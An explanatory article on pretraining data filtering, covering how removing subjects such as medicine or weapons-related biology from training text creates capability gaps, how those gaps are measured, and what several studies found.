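# Content Removed From Training Data and the Capability Gaps It Leaves in Different Domains

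## What is removed, and how a gap is measured

Data filtering means deleting or masking selected content in a language model's training text before training starts. Some developers use it to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, out of a model that should stay useful for everything else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested it on medicine as a harmless stand-in, because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities. They removed medical content from a large collection of educational web pages and trained models from scratch on the rest. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, one drawn from Indian entrance papers and the other from the US licensing exam. It did as well as a model trained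 on the full collection on science and mathematics questions outside biology and medicine, including physics, but slightly worse on biology.

The first and by far the longest stage of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous corpus. Most of the facts it can later recall come from this stage. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained their *Deep Ignorance* models on about 500 billion tokens from some 410 million web documents, then on another 50 billion tokens richer in scientific and instructional text. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It can add facts, but often it mainly teaches the model how to answer. Rathi and Radford's models correctly answered 23% of a set of multiple-choice questions before fine-tuning on 122,000 examples of the format,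 and 66% after it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Two appear very often in this literature. MMLU has four-option questions on 57 topics, from law to college biology. WMDP, also multiple choice, tests facts that are closely related to weapons work but not dangerous themselves, so researchers use it as a proxy for knowledge they would rather not test directly.

### Removed, kept and adjacent subjects

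The removed subject, which papers often call the forget domain, is whatever the filter is meant to delete. The kept subjects, or retain domain, are everything the developer wants the model to keep knowing. An adjacent subject is a kept subject close in content to the removed one. Which label a subject gets depends on the experiment. Rathi and Radford removed medicine, as did Glarou and Jaggi in *DETER* (2026), and in both cases biology is the adjacent subject. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, biology is the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues removed only part of biology, roughly the virology and genetic engineering that could help someone build a weapon, and wanted to keep what is taught in school and college courses.

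The measured gap depends on how the removed domain is defined. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in the exams they planned to use. It included symptoms, treatments, medical devices, physiology, virology and neurology, but excluded psychiatry, epidemiology, pregnancy and childcare. A model filtered this way may do very badly on questions about catheters and still do reasonably well on depression, so its gap "in medicine" is a gap in the topics those exams cover. Some material is too close to the boundary to be a useful test of either side. O'Brien and colleagues left MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions out of their score for harmless biology because both overlap heavily with what they had set out to remove.

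### How a filter works

Most filters use a classifier, a program that scores each document or token by how likely it is to belong to the subject being removed. The developer sets a threshold and deletes whatever scores above it. Precision and recall measure how well the filter works. Precision is the share of the deleted text that belonged to the subject, so a filter with high precision deletes little harmless text. Recall is the share of the subject's text that the filter caught, so a filter with high recall misses little of it.

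Suppose a corpus of 10,000 documents contains 1,000 medical ones. (The counts here are invented.) The same classifier, at three thresholds, might do this:

| Threshold | Documents deleted | Of these, medical | Of these, harmless | Precision | Recall | Medical documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 570 | 30 | 95% | 57% | 430 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 85% | 85% | 150 |
| 0.1 | 1,900 | 980 | 920 | 52% | 98% | 20 |

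Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches 130 more medical documents but also removes 770 more harmless ones. The harmless documents removed are those that look most like medicine, and many of them are about biology. A filter can therefore remove most of a neighbouring subject while leaving the rest of the corpus nearly intact. For example, if the corpus holds 1,000 biology documents and they account for 600 of the 920 harmless documents removed, the filter removes 60% of the biology documents and 4% of the other 8,000 harmless documents.

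Real filters fall at various points along this range. Rathi and Radford mostly used the threshold with the highest F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the invented table, the middle row has the highest F1, at 0.85 against 0.71 and 0.68 for the other rows. O'Brien and colleagues strongly favoured recall. Their simplest filter deleted any document containing two or more terms from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. On labelled test documents it reached 98% recall. Its precision was 58% when the test set came from the WMDP authors' collections, mainly scientific papers, and 44% once the set also included ordinary web pages, since precision depends on the text being filtered as well as on the filter.

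The shares deleted make the cost clearer. The blocklist alone took out 8.42% of the pretraining documents. When O'Brien and colleagues passed its catch on to a trained classifier with a threshold of 0.5, only 0.94% went. If the classifier was right, then roughly nine in ten of the documents that the blocklist deleted by itself were not about the target at all. (It may not have been right, and the team preferred to over-delete: for most of its classifier-based filters it used a threshold of 0.0105, low enough to discard a document on quite faint suspicion.)

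Whether a stricter filter is better depends on which retained knowledge is measured. In experiments by Shilov and colleagues, the stricter of two filters produced more forgetting of biology at a given level of general knowledge, partly because it also removed material adjacent to biology. But the milder filter gave a better trade-off between forgetting biology and keeping the adjacent knowledge.

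Filters also differ in the size of the unit they remove. A document filter has to keep or delete each document whole, even if only part of it is medical. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so a good deal of medical text remains in documents not marked as medical. A token filter acts on individual tokens within a document. One version leaves the medical tokens in place as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other also replaces them with a blank placeholder, so the model never receives them as input either.

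### The capability gap and the relative score

A capability gap is how much worse a filtered model performs on one subject than an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering shrinks the corpus, and a model trained on less text may be worse at everything for that reason alone. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained their filtered models on part of the remaining text a second time, so that the token counts matched. A filtered model has a separate gap for each subject tested, and ideally most of these gaps are close to zero.

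The obvious measure is the drop in accuracy, but a drop in percentage points can mislead, because a multiple-choice test gives marks for guessing. The relative score takes those marks out:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

A score of 1 means no loss and 0 means that nothing above guessing survives. In an Anthropic experiment on weapons-related text, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported accuracies of 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it, on questions where guessing earns 25%:

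(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67

So a drop of 2.9 points is a loss of one third. Chen and colleagues report a margin of ±0.4 points on each accuracy, which matters more after the subtraction than before it. If the two accuracies are off by the full margin in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 0.59 or as high as 0.75.

The same arithmetic shows the floor effect, in which a model near chance has little accuracy left to lose. The unfiltered model here stood only 8.7 points above guessing, so even total erasure of the subject could not have lowered its accuracy by much more than that. Had it started at 85%, a fall of 2.9 points would have given a relative score of 0.95, a minor loss. A small drop can therefore reflect a large gap, and equal drops on different benchmarks may reflect gaps of very different sizes. At the extreme, an unfiltered model at 26% has only one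 point to lose, and with margins of ±0.4 no filter could produce a convincing result. Rathi and Radford gave up testing their smaller models on the medical exams because even the unfiltered ones were too weak for a gap to show.

Random guessing can also be the wrong baseline. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on the biology part of WMDP scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models shown only the answer options all got the same 405 of its 1,273 questions right. Correct answers reached this way don't measure knowledge of virology, and filtering the training data cannot remove them. The team therefore added two stricter tests. One drops those 405 questions. The other uses a cloze format, which hides the options and counts whichever of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as its choice.

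The two tests give very different results for the same pair of models. With the strictest filter applied throughout training, accuracy on the first test fell from 42.97% to 35.37%, a relative score of 0.58. On the cloze test it fell from 36.34% to 24.44%, which is chance level and a relative score of about zero. The question sets differ somewhat, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the same filter can appear to leave over half of the capability or none of it, depending on the test. The cloze figure is probably the better guide to what the model can recall unaided, since visible options allow elimination and other test-taking tricks.

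One way around the floor is to measure loss instead of accuracy. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, so lower is better. If filtering cuts that probability from 20% to 10% on a question the model was already getting wrong, loss rises but accuracy stays the same. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss in models ranging from 113 million to about a billion parameters. Even in the smallest, plain filtering raised loss by 1.39 on medical answers, 0.49 on biology and 0.03 on general subjects. At that size, accuracy scores could easily have hidden both the gap and its decline in subjects further from medicine.

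Few people have a feel for what a loss increase of 1.39 means, so Rathi and Radford translate it into training compute. They estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model on the subject. If it needs only a hundredth of what the filtered model used, the filter has caused a 100-fold compute slowdown. For prose and computer code, which have no answer options to guess among, Chen and colleagues use perplexity, a measure of prediction error calculated from loss. Their relative score is 2 minus the ratio of filtered to unfiltered perplexity, so a rise from 10 to 10.5 gives 0.95. This score is not directly comparable with the multiple-choice score, although both use the same scale, because 0.95 here means a 5% rise in perplexity, while 0.95 on an exam means a 5% loss of the marks above guessing.

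### Knowledge, propensity and three separate questions

All of these measures concern knowledge, meaning precise information a model can state or use. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering affects propensities differently. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. A fact about a particular virus appears in a small part of the corpus, so removing that part can remove the model's knowledge of it. Rudeness does not depend on any particular fact, so there may be no small set of pages whose deletion would prevent it. This hypothesis was prompted by the mixed results other teams had when filtering toxic text, and it is a reason not to assume that results about missing facts also apply to behaviour.

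Three questions follow, and answering one does not answer the others. The first is how large the gap is in each subject, including subjects nobody meant to affect. Relative scores and losses address this, within the limits above. The second is how the model behaves inside the gap. A relative score of 0.67 does not show whether the model would admit ignorance or make something up if asked the same things in ordinary conversation, or whether it would do well if given the relevant page. The third is whether results in one area predict results in another. Developers test a few subjects and release the model for use in every subject, often after further fine-tuning on something narrow, so in practice they assume an answer to this question, whether or not they have evidence for it.

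## Why removing text may cost one ability and spare another

The size of a gap depends on whether the remaining text can substitute for what the filter removed. If only twelve documents mention the year a certain library opened, a filter that catches all twelve removes the fact, and the model can't recover it from the other documents. But textbooks explain long division, and forum answers and bookkeeping manuals use it, so a model could probably still learn the method without any one of these sources. Most of the evidence for this comes from researchers who were not studying safety filters.

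### Facts that rest on few documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents relevant to each question in two collections of factual questions. Their software linked the names in every document to entries in a database, and counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the main subject of the question and the answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, any document naming both Dante and Florence counted. This test is loose, and when the team read a sample of 300 documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

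Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. The largest BLOOM model, an open multilingual system with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. The pattern is unlikely to be specific to one corpus, because ordering the questions by number of relevant documents gave similar results in all five corpora the team examined (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97).

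Questions about rare facts could simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues point out that human annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, but those annotators had the background text in front of them, so they didn't have to recall the answers. The retraining experiment is more convincing. The team trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a cleaned-up web crawl. They then sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest.

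The second model was much less accurate on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Some of this loss is not due to the missing facts, because the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. The two models hardly differed on rare questions, since the first model already got most of them wrong. Because of this floor effect, the largest measured gap from a filter will be on a subject's well-known facts.

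Kandpal and colleagues also gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer to each question. With that paragraph, the models no longer did worse on rare facts. The shortage of documents had left them without those facts but still able to find an answer in a text they were given. Increasing model size improved accuracy on rare facts much more slowly. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, the team estimated that a model would need over 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. This 2022 estimate varies only model size, so it is a poor guide to later models that differ in many other ways.

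*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) found that accuracy in arithmetic also depended on frequency, at least in the models of the time, even though the same method works for multiplying by 24 and by 23. The researchers counted how often each number appears in the Pile, the 800-gigabyte corpus used to train the open model GPT-J, and compared the model's accuracy on the most and least frequent tenths of the numbers. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right overall, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent numbers than for the least frequent. For addition, overall accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. There was very little difference for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

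This evidence is correlational because Razeghi and colleagues did not retrain any models. Frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply regardless of the corpus. Even the "rare" numbers in the test appeared millions of times, so deleting one subject would barely change their counts. The result does show that a model can seem to have learned a general method while its accuracy varies with how often the inputs appeared in training.

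### Tracing an answer back to its documents

Counting documents requires a guess in advance about which ones matter. An influence function estimates this from the model itself. The ideal experiment would delete one document, retrain the model and see how far the probability of a given answer had moved, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. The estimate replaces the deletion with a tiny change in the document's weight during training, in three steps:

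1. Calculate which way the document pushes the model's parameters. This is the gradient of the loss on that document.
2. Work out how far the parameters would really move, given that every other document pulls on them too. This depends on the curvature of the total loss, written H.
3. Calculate how much the log-probability of the answer changes when the parameters move that far.

Put together:

influence = −(gradient of the answer's log-probability) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the document's loss)

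In an invented model with a single parameter, raising the parameter lowers the document's loss at a rate of 2 and raises the answer's log-probability at a rate of 3, and the curvature is 4. The document's influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5, so it made the answer more likely. If the rest of the corpus constrained the parameter ten times as strongly, the curvature would be 40 and the document's influence would be only 0.15.

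H has a row and a column for every parameter, and a real model has billions of parameters, so researchers approximate H. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes the first use of the method on language models this large, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the training documents that influenced the output were more abstractly related to it. The patterns changed so much with size that the team was unsure how far its conclusions applied to a bigger model.

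Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the method to compare recall with reasoning in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they scored 5 million pretraining documents against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved simple math, such as two-step sums like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. For each model, they used only tasks it got right at least 80% of the time.

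The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, whose questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although some answers and intermediate steps appeared in lower-ranked documents in the sample. The high-ranking documents tended to show the method. Code or formulas for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

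A document that helped the models with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation, nor did most pairs of questions that required different kinds of reasoning. This last result makes the study less reassuring, because the models seem to have learned how to find slopes from documents about slopes, and a filter that removed every such document might well remove the method too.

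The 5 million documents are only a sample of the pretraining data, and the ones that mattered most for reasoning could have been outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the high-ranking documents were plainly relevant and documents containing the answers ranked low. In the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a bigger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, although one might expect the opposite. They suggest that a fact must appear many times in the training data before a model memorises it, though the result may also be noise. The team also used fine-tuning data to test whether the scores predict the effect of removing documents. Deleting the most influential documents and retraining lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than deleting the same number at random.

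### Taking code out

A filter deletes a whole category of text, and the effect of losing it may not equal the sum of the individual documents' small influences. Several teams have added or withheld code entirely. Ruis and colleagues found that code was far more common among the documents with the most influence on reasoning than its share of the corpus would predict, but these included documents that hurt reasoning as well as ones that helped. Their scores therefore don't show what would happen if all code were removed.

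*To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested what code contributes to other abilities, using models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The paper reports that, compared with training on text alone, adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, world knowledge by up to 4.2%, and coding itself twelvefold. The percentages are relative gains, so a reasoning score of 50 would rise to about 54 at most. Withholding code therefore cuts coding ability to about a twelfth and lowers the other abilities by a few per cent. An earlier paper, *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), also found that a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code beat a text-only model of the same size on most reasoning tasks.

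*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) reports that more code in the training data improved results on tasks with structured output but worsened them on tasks that need linguistic or real-world knowledge. In the experiments that held the total amount of training data fixed, part of the harm was presumably due to displacement, since more code left less room for factual prose. Similarly, a developer who uses a safety filter to delete a subject and then refills the corpus with other text may see some of the remaining subjects improve slightly, for reasons unrelated to what the deleted text contained.

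The order of training also matters. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a base model trained on 150 billion tokens of mathematics scored 20.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Training on 400 billion tokens of code before the mathematics raised the score to 21.9%, while mixing the two lowered it to 17.6%. When the model could write Python programs to get its answers, the mixture did best, at 19.7% against 11.4% for mathematics alone. The effect of code in these tests therefore depended on how it was combined with the mathematics and whether the model could use Python. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) finds that specific types of training data generated by simple algorithms strengthen particular algorithmic skills.

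*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment that nearly reversed the deliberate removal of code from the web corpus C4. When the team replaced up to half of C4 with Python, 4.2-billion-parameter models kept their scores on natural-language tasks and improved greatly on bAbI, which tests whether a model can keep track of a changing situation. The gains were less clear with another web corpus, OSCAR, probably because it already contained code, the team thinks. If so, that code had already supplied much of the benefit.

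### What a small residue can support

GPT-2's French is a cleaner example of an ability that survived a filter. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) removed non-English pages from the model's web training text. They were surprised that it could still translate a little French, so they ran a language detector over the corpus. The detector found 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text, or 0.025%. Some of it was in quotations on English pages, such as a politician's remark in a Canadian news story, and these often came with a translation.

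The team tested translation by putting pairs of matching English and French sentences in the prompt, followed by a new sentence to translate. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than an earlier method that swapped each word for its dictionary equivalent. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, while the best system trained without paired translations reached 33.5. The difference between the two directions makes sense if translation draws on separate skills in reading one language and writing the other. GPT-2 had learned to write English from the rest of the corpus, so it only needed to recognise French to translate into English, but translating into French required it to write in a language it had barely seen.

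Ten megabytes of French is also more text than the percentage suggests. At about six bytes a word, it is over a million and a half words, and common words and constructions recur thousands of times. Ten megabytes of virology text would repeat the field's basic vocabulary just as often, but it might state a given detail about a given virus once or not at all. So whether a model can learn an ability from the text left after filtering probably depends on how often that text repeats what the ability requires. Radford and colleagues did not train a second model without the stray French, so its role in the model's French ability is only inferred, though it is hard to think of another source.

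Rathi and Radford take the case as an argument for filtering tokens instead of whole documents. They add that influence estimates can vary substantially between tokens in the same document, so most of a kept page's effect on what a model learns about a removed subject may come from one line.

### Models trained on text from before a date

A cut-off date for training data removes text about later events and can also remove whole subjects, such as digital computing. Researchers build models with cut-off dates mainly for history and forecasting, where a model that has read about an outcome can't be used to forecast it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several others, including TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small English models with cut-offs between 2011 and 2022, and Ranke-4B, whose cut-offs run from 1913 to 1946.

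*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) compares two models with the same design and training compute. Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, and its "modern twin" learned from recent web pages. The two performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on knowledge. Dropping the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved that gap.

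We would expect this pattern if learning a fact depends on particular documents, while basic skills can be learned from many kinds. Talkie's numeracy also suggests that simple number skills don't require code in the training data. But the two corpora differ in far more than date. Old books and newspapers are transcribed by scanning software that garbles words. In the team's experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from this text as from the same text transcribed by people, or about 70% as efficiently after a simple clean-up. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects account for some of the remaining shortfall.

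The wording of a test can also create an apparent gap. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested their own 7.24-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Removing scenes with modern topics barely changed the model's score, from 36.1% to 36.2%. Rewriting the remaining scenes in older prose raised it to 40.0%, but lowered the score of a modern model, GPT-2 XL, from 48.2% to 41.2%. A model can therefore have an ability that a test fails to measure because its language is unfamiliar. Filtering out a field's jargon could have a similar effect on questions written in that jargon.

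Luo and colleagues also asked several historical models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. An answer counted under their strict standard if it gave the right year and added correct information about the event:

| Model | Cut-off | Events before the cut-off | Events after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, before fine-tuning | 1930 | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Talkie, after fine-tuning | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
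| TypewriterLM, before fine-tuning | 1913 | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, best fine-tuned version | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |

The zeros in talkie's second row are the most informative, because that model can demonstrably recall events it has read about. We can learn little from a zero beside 0.9%. The rise from 2.9% to 34.5% is again probably due to fine-tuning that taught the model how to answer.

Some later facts got through anyway. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws, and it also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a flaw in the library records. The recorded date for a journal could be the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter.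 Such leaks are small, and each restores only the facts in the leaked volume. GPT-2 gained much more from the French left in its training data, which fits the idea that leftover text helps more with repetitive skills than with scattered facts.

### Working out what was deleted

A filter can remove every statement of a fact and still leave clues to it. Suppose a filter deletes every page that gives the location of a town called K, but separate pages still give its distance from Lisbon, Oslo and Athens. During training, the model gets better at predicting these distances. It could store each distance separately, or it could store K's location and derive the distances from it. As pages mention K's distance from more cities, storing the location comes to take less capacity than storing every distance. A model that stored the location might then be able to give it when asked, although no page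 in its training data does.

Rathi and Radford have a related worry that the version of their token filter that leaves medical words visible might still let the model form a useful representation of those words from the surrounding text. On this point they cite Berglund and colleagues (2023) and Treutlein and colleagues (2024). Blanking the words out avoids the problem but makes the surrounding text less coherent.

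Talkie's attempts at computer programming give some idea of how far a model can get without the relevant text, though here the clues were in the prompt and not in the training data. Levine and colleagues used a standard set of Python problems. One of them went like this:

1. The prompt opened with several randomly chosen Python functions as examples.
2. It then showed a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet.
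3. Last came the name and description of a second function, which should decode the message.
4. Talkie wrote the body of the second function by repeating the first with the plus sign changed to a minus.

The model's correct answer copied the example with one character changed. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions, but it might also have been luck, since they counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. All the correct programs from their pre-1931 models were either one simple line or a small edit to an example. These models improved slowly with scale but did far worse than their modern counterparts.

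Later history is harder to infer, and the models mostly fail to do so. If a model could work out later events from earlier ones, descriptions of them would surprise it no more than descriptions of earlier events. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise, the number of bits it needs per byte of text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues saw a similar rise in three historical models, while a modern Llama model stayed roughly flat. Some of the rise may reflect a general unfamiliarity with later subjects and styles rather than failed inference. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cut-off, reports that surprise at later years also rose in models of older text whose corpus did not stop in 1840, including one trained on a collection that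 contained the test work itself. *Wieszcz-XIX* reviews research from 2021 which found that language models do worse on text from after their training period and that increasing model size alone does not fix this.

### What to expect of a filtered model

If these mechanisms carry over to deliberate filtering, it should most reduce a model's knowledge of specific facts, especially when the model has to recall them unaided, and supplying the relevant page should recover much of the loss. This is fairly well supported, because Kandpal and colleagues removed documents and retrained. General skills such as arithmetic or following an argument should survive the loss of one factual subject. The code experiments make that plausible, since withholding code, a large and influential category, reduced other abilities by only a few per cent, but code is a single, unusual case. The influence scores are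 consistent with this, but they only estimate the effects of removals that nobody carried out.

Deleting documents should also weaken a model's knowledge of related subjects where those documents were the main source. If medical pages were removed, the model would lose the biology taught mainly on those pages but keep the biology that ordinary textbooks also cover. The loss would be uneven within biology, and an average score for the subject could hide it.

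A filter that misses a small share of the relevant documents should leave much of a model's accuracy intact. In the BLOOM results, accuracy rose from about 25% to 55% as the number of relevant documents went from ten to ten thousand. If accuracy rises evenly with each tenfold increase, each increase adds about ten points. For a fact covered by ten thousand documents, removing 90% of them would then lower accuracy from 55% to 45%, removing 99% would lower it to 35%, and removing 99.9% would lower it to 25%. This is a rough estimate from correlational data, and it assumes that the remaining documents are as informative as the removed ones.

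Whether the gap widens or narrows as models get larger should depend on how much of the subject gets through the filter. Larger models learn more from each document. A larger model trained on unfiltered data will therefore learn more of a subject's rare facts, and a filtered model that saw nothing on the subject will fall further behind it. But a larger filtered model will also learn more from whatever the filter missed.

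## Language models trained with a subject removed

Several teams have tested these expectations by training language models from scratch on data with a chosen subject removed. Chen and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. O'Brien and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, removed the biology closest to weapons work. Rathi and Radford removed medicine. Each team also trained an unfiltered model of the same design to measure the effect of the removal directly.

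Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models that they describe as medium-sized, but they don't give a parameter count. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool so that both models in a pair learned from the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and anyone can download them. Of the three studies, only Rathi and Radford's reports how the gap changes with model size. They trained a series of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, giving each roughly the amount of text that makes the best use of its compute budget. They used educational web pages because even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did badly on medical questions after training on ordinary web pages, so filtering would have had little ability to remove.

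### What happened to the removed subject

The one-third loss that Chen and colleagues measured on WMDP depends on the threshold they chose. Their classifier scores every document for harmfulness, and they reported the result for a cut-off of 0.939, where no test of harmless capabilities showed a significant drop. A stricter cut-off would presumably have removed more of the subject and weakened other capabilities more.

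O'Brien and colleagues tried two filters, the blocklist alone and a two-step filter that deletes only what a classifier also flags, at two stages of training. The first stage used web text. The last 50 billion tokens were half web text and half academic papers, encyclopaedia articles and worked questions. Crossing the filters with the stages gives four filtered models:

| Filter in the first stage | Filter in the last stage | Weapons-related biology, options shown | Weapons-related biology, options hidden | MMLU, all 57 topics |
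|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Blocklist | Two-step | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Two-step | Two-step | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
| Two-step | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% |

With the options hidden, all four filtered models scored within two percentage points of the 25% expected from guessing. The team also had a Claude model write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models again scored close to chance on these, except when they were given the abstract.

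With the options visible, the filtered models keep about half of the unfiltered model's above-chance score. Some of that is surely test-taking skill. But if the 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone needed no knowledge of the subject, filtering should barely have lowered scores on them. The unfiltered model got 73.33% of them right, and the model trained with the blocklist throughout got 49.14%, a relative score of 0.50. On the remaining questions the two models scored 43.20% and 34.68%, a relative score of 0.53, so the relative loss was about the same on both sets. Perhaps picking the most plausible of four statements about viruses takes some knowledge of viruses, which the filter also removed.

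A filtered model might also score badly because the filter deleted examples of the test format along with the subject. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after filtering them with the blocklist. The unfiltered model's score on the harder weapons questions rose from 43.55% to 45.62%, and the filtered model's from 33.87% to 35.83%. Because both gained about two points, unfamiliarity with the format can't explain the gap between them.

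However, their unfiltered model was itself weak. The team stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full set of weapons-related biology questions. On the harder subset, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size trained on far more text, scores 64.63%. The experiment therefore shows that the filter blocks what a modest model would have learned.

Rathi and Radford filtered medical content from training data, and the resulting models learned almost no medicine. The models scored near chance on medical exams whether the filter removed whole documents or individual tokens, though token filtering lowered scores more on the US medical licensing exam and on MMLU's medical topics.

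Chen and colleagues' filter looks the weakest of the three, but the tests are too different to rank them. Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with visible options, the format in which O'Brien and colleagues' filters also left about half of the score. Their subject was also broader, including chemistry and nuclear physics, and they tuned the threshold to protect harmless knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much.

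### Removing words instead of pages

Token filtering keeps the harmless parts of a page that mixes harmless and harmful text, but it needs a label for every word, and nobody has a large corpus with every medical word labeled.

Rathi and Radford labelled medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into thousands of separate signals, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They took one built for Google's Gemma 2 9B, had one Claude model describe what each signal responds to and another decide which descriptions were medical, and discarded unreliable descriptions. This left 600 signals. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these signals were far above their usual level. To catch whole phrases, they then spread the label to any neighbouring token with some medical activity, and repeated this until nothing changed. In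 "insert the catheter", for example, the first two words are part of the medical instruction even though neither is a medical term.

Running a model of that size over an entire corpus would cost too much, so the team used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It processes text in both directions, because only the surrounding words show whether "virus" means an infection or a computer program. Its F1 score on held-out web pages was 0.894. The document classifier scored 0.941 on an easier task.

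Both versions of the token filter use the classifier's labels. Loss masking leaves the medical words visible to the model, and removal blanks them out.

To compare token filtering with document filtering fairly, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models at a range of thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same increase in prediction loss on medical articles, token filtering raised loss on biology articles less than document filtering did. This advantage held across the range of thresholds they tried.

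### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford report that, for the largest models, the compute slowdown on medical text was more than 7,000 times with token removal and around 30 times with document filtering.

The calculation starts from the unfiltered models. As their training compute grows, their loss on medical text falls along a nearly straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the loss is 4.0 at one unit of compute and falls by a tenth with every tenfold increase:

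| Compute of the unfiltered model | Loss on medical text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 3.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 |

Suppose a filtered model trained with 1,000 units of compute has a medical loss of 3.60. An unfiltered model reaches that loss with 10 units, so the slowdown is 100. If the filtered model's loss had been 4.00, only 11% higher, the slowdown would have been 1,000. Loss falls so slowly with compute that modest differences in loss produce large differences in slowdown. On a logarithmic scale, 7,000 is about 2.6 times as far from 1 as 30 is, which is probably a better guide to the difference between the two filters than the 230-fold ratio.

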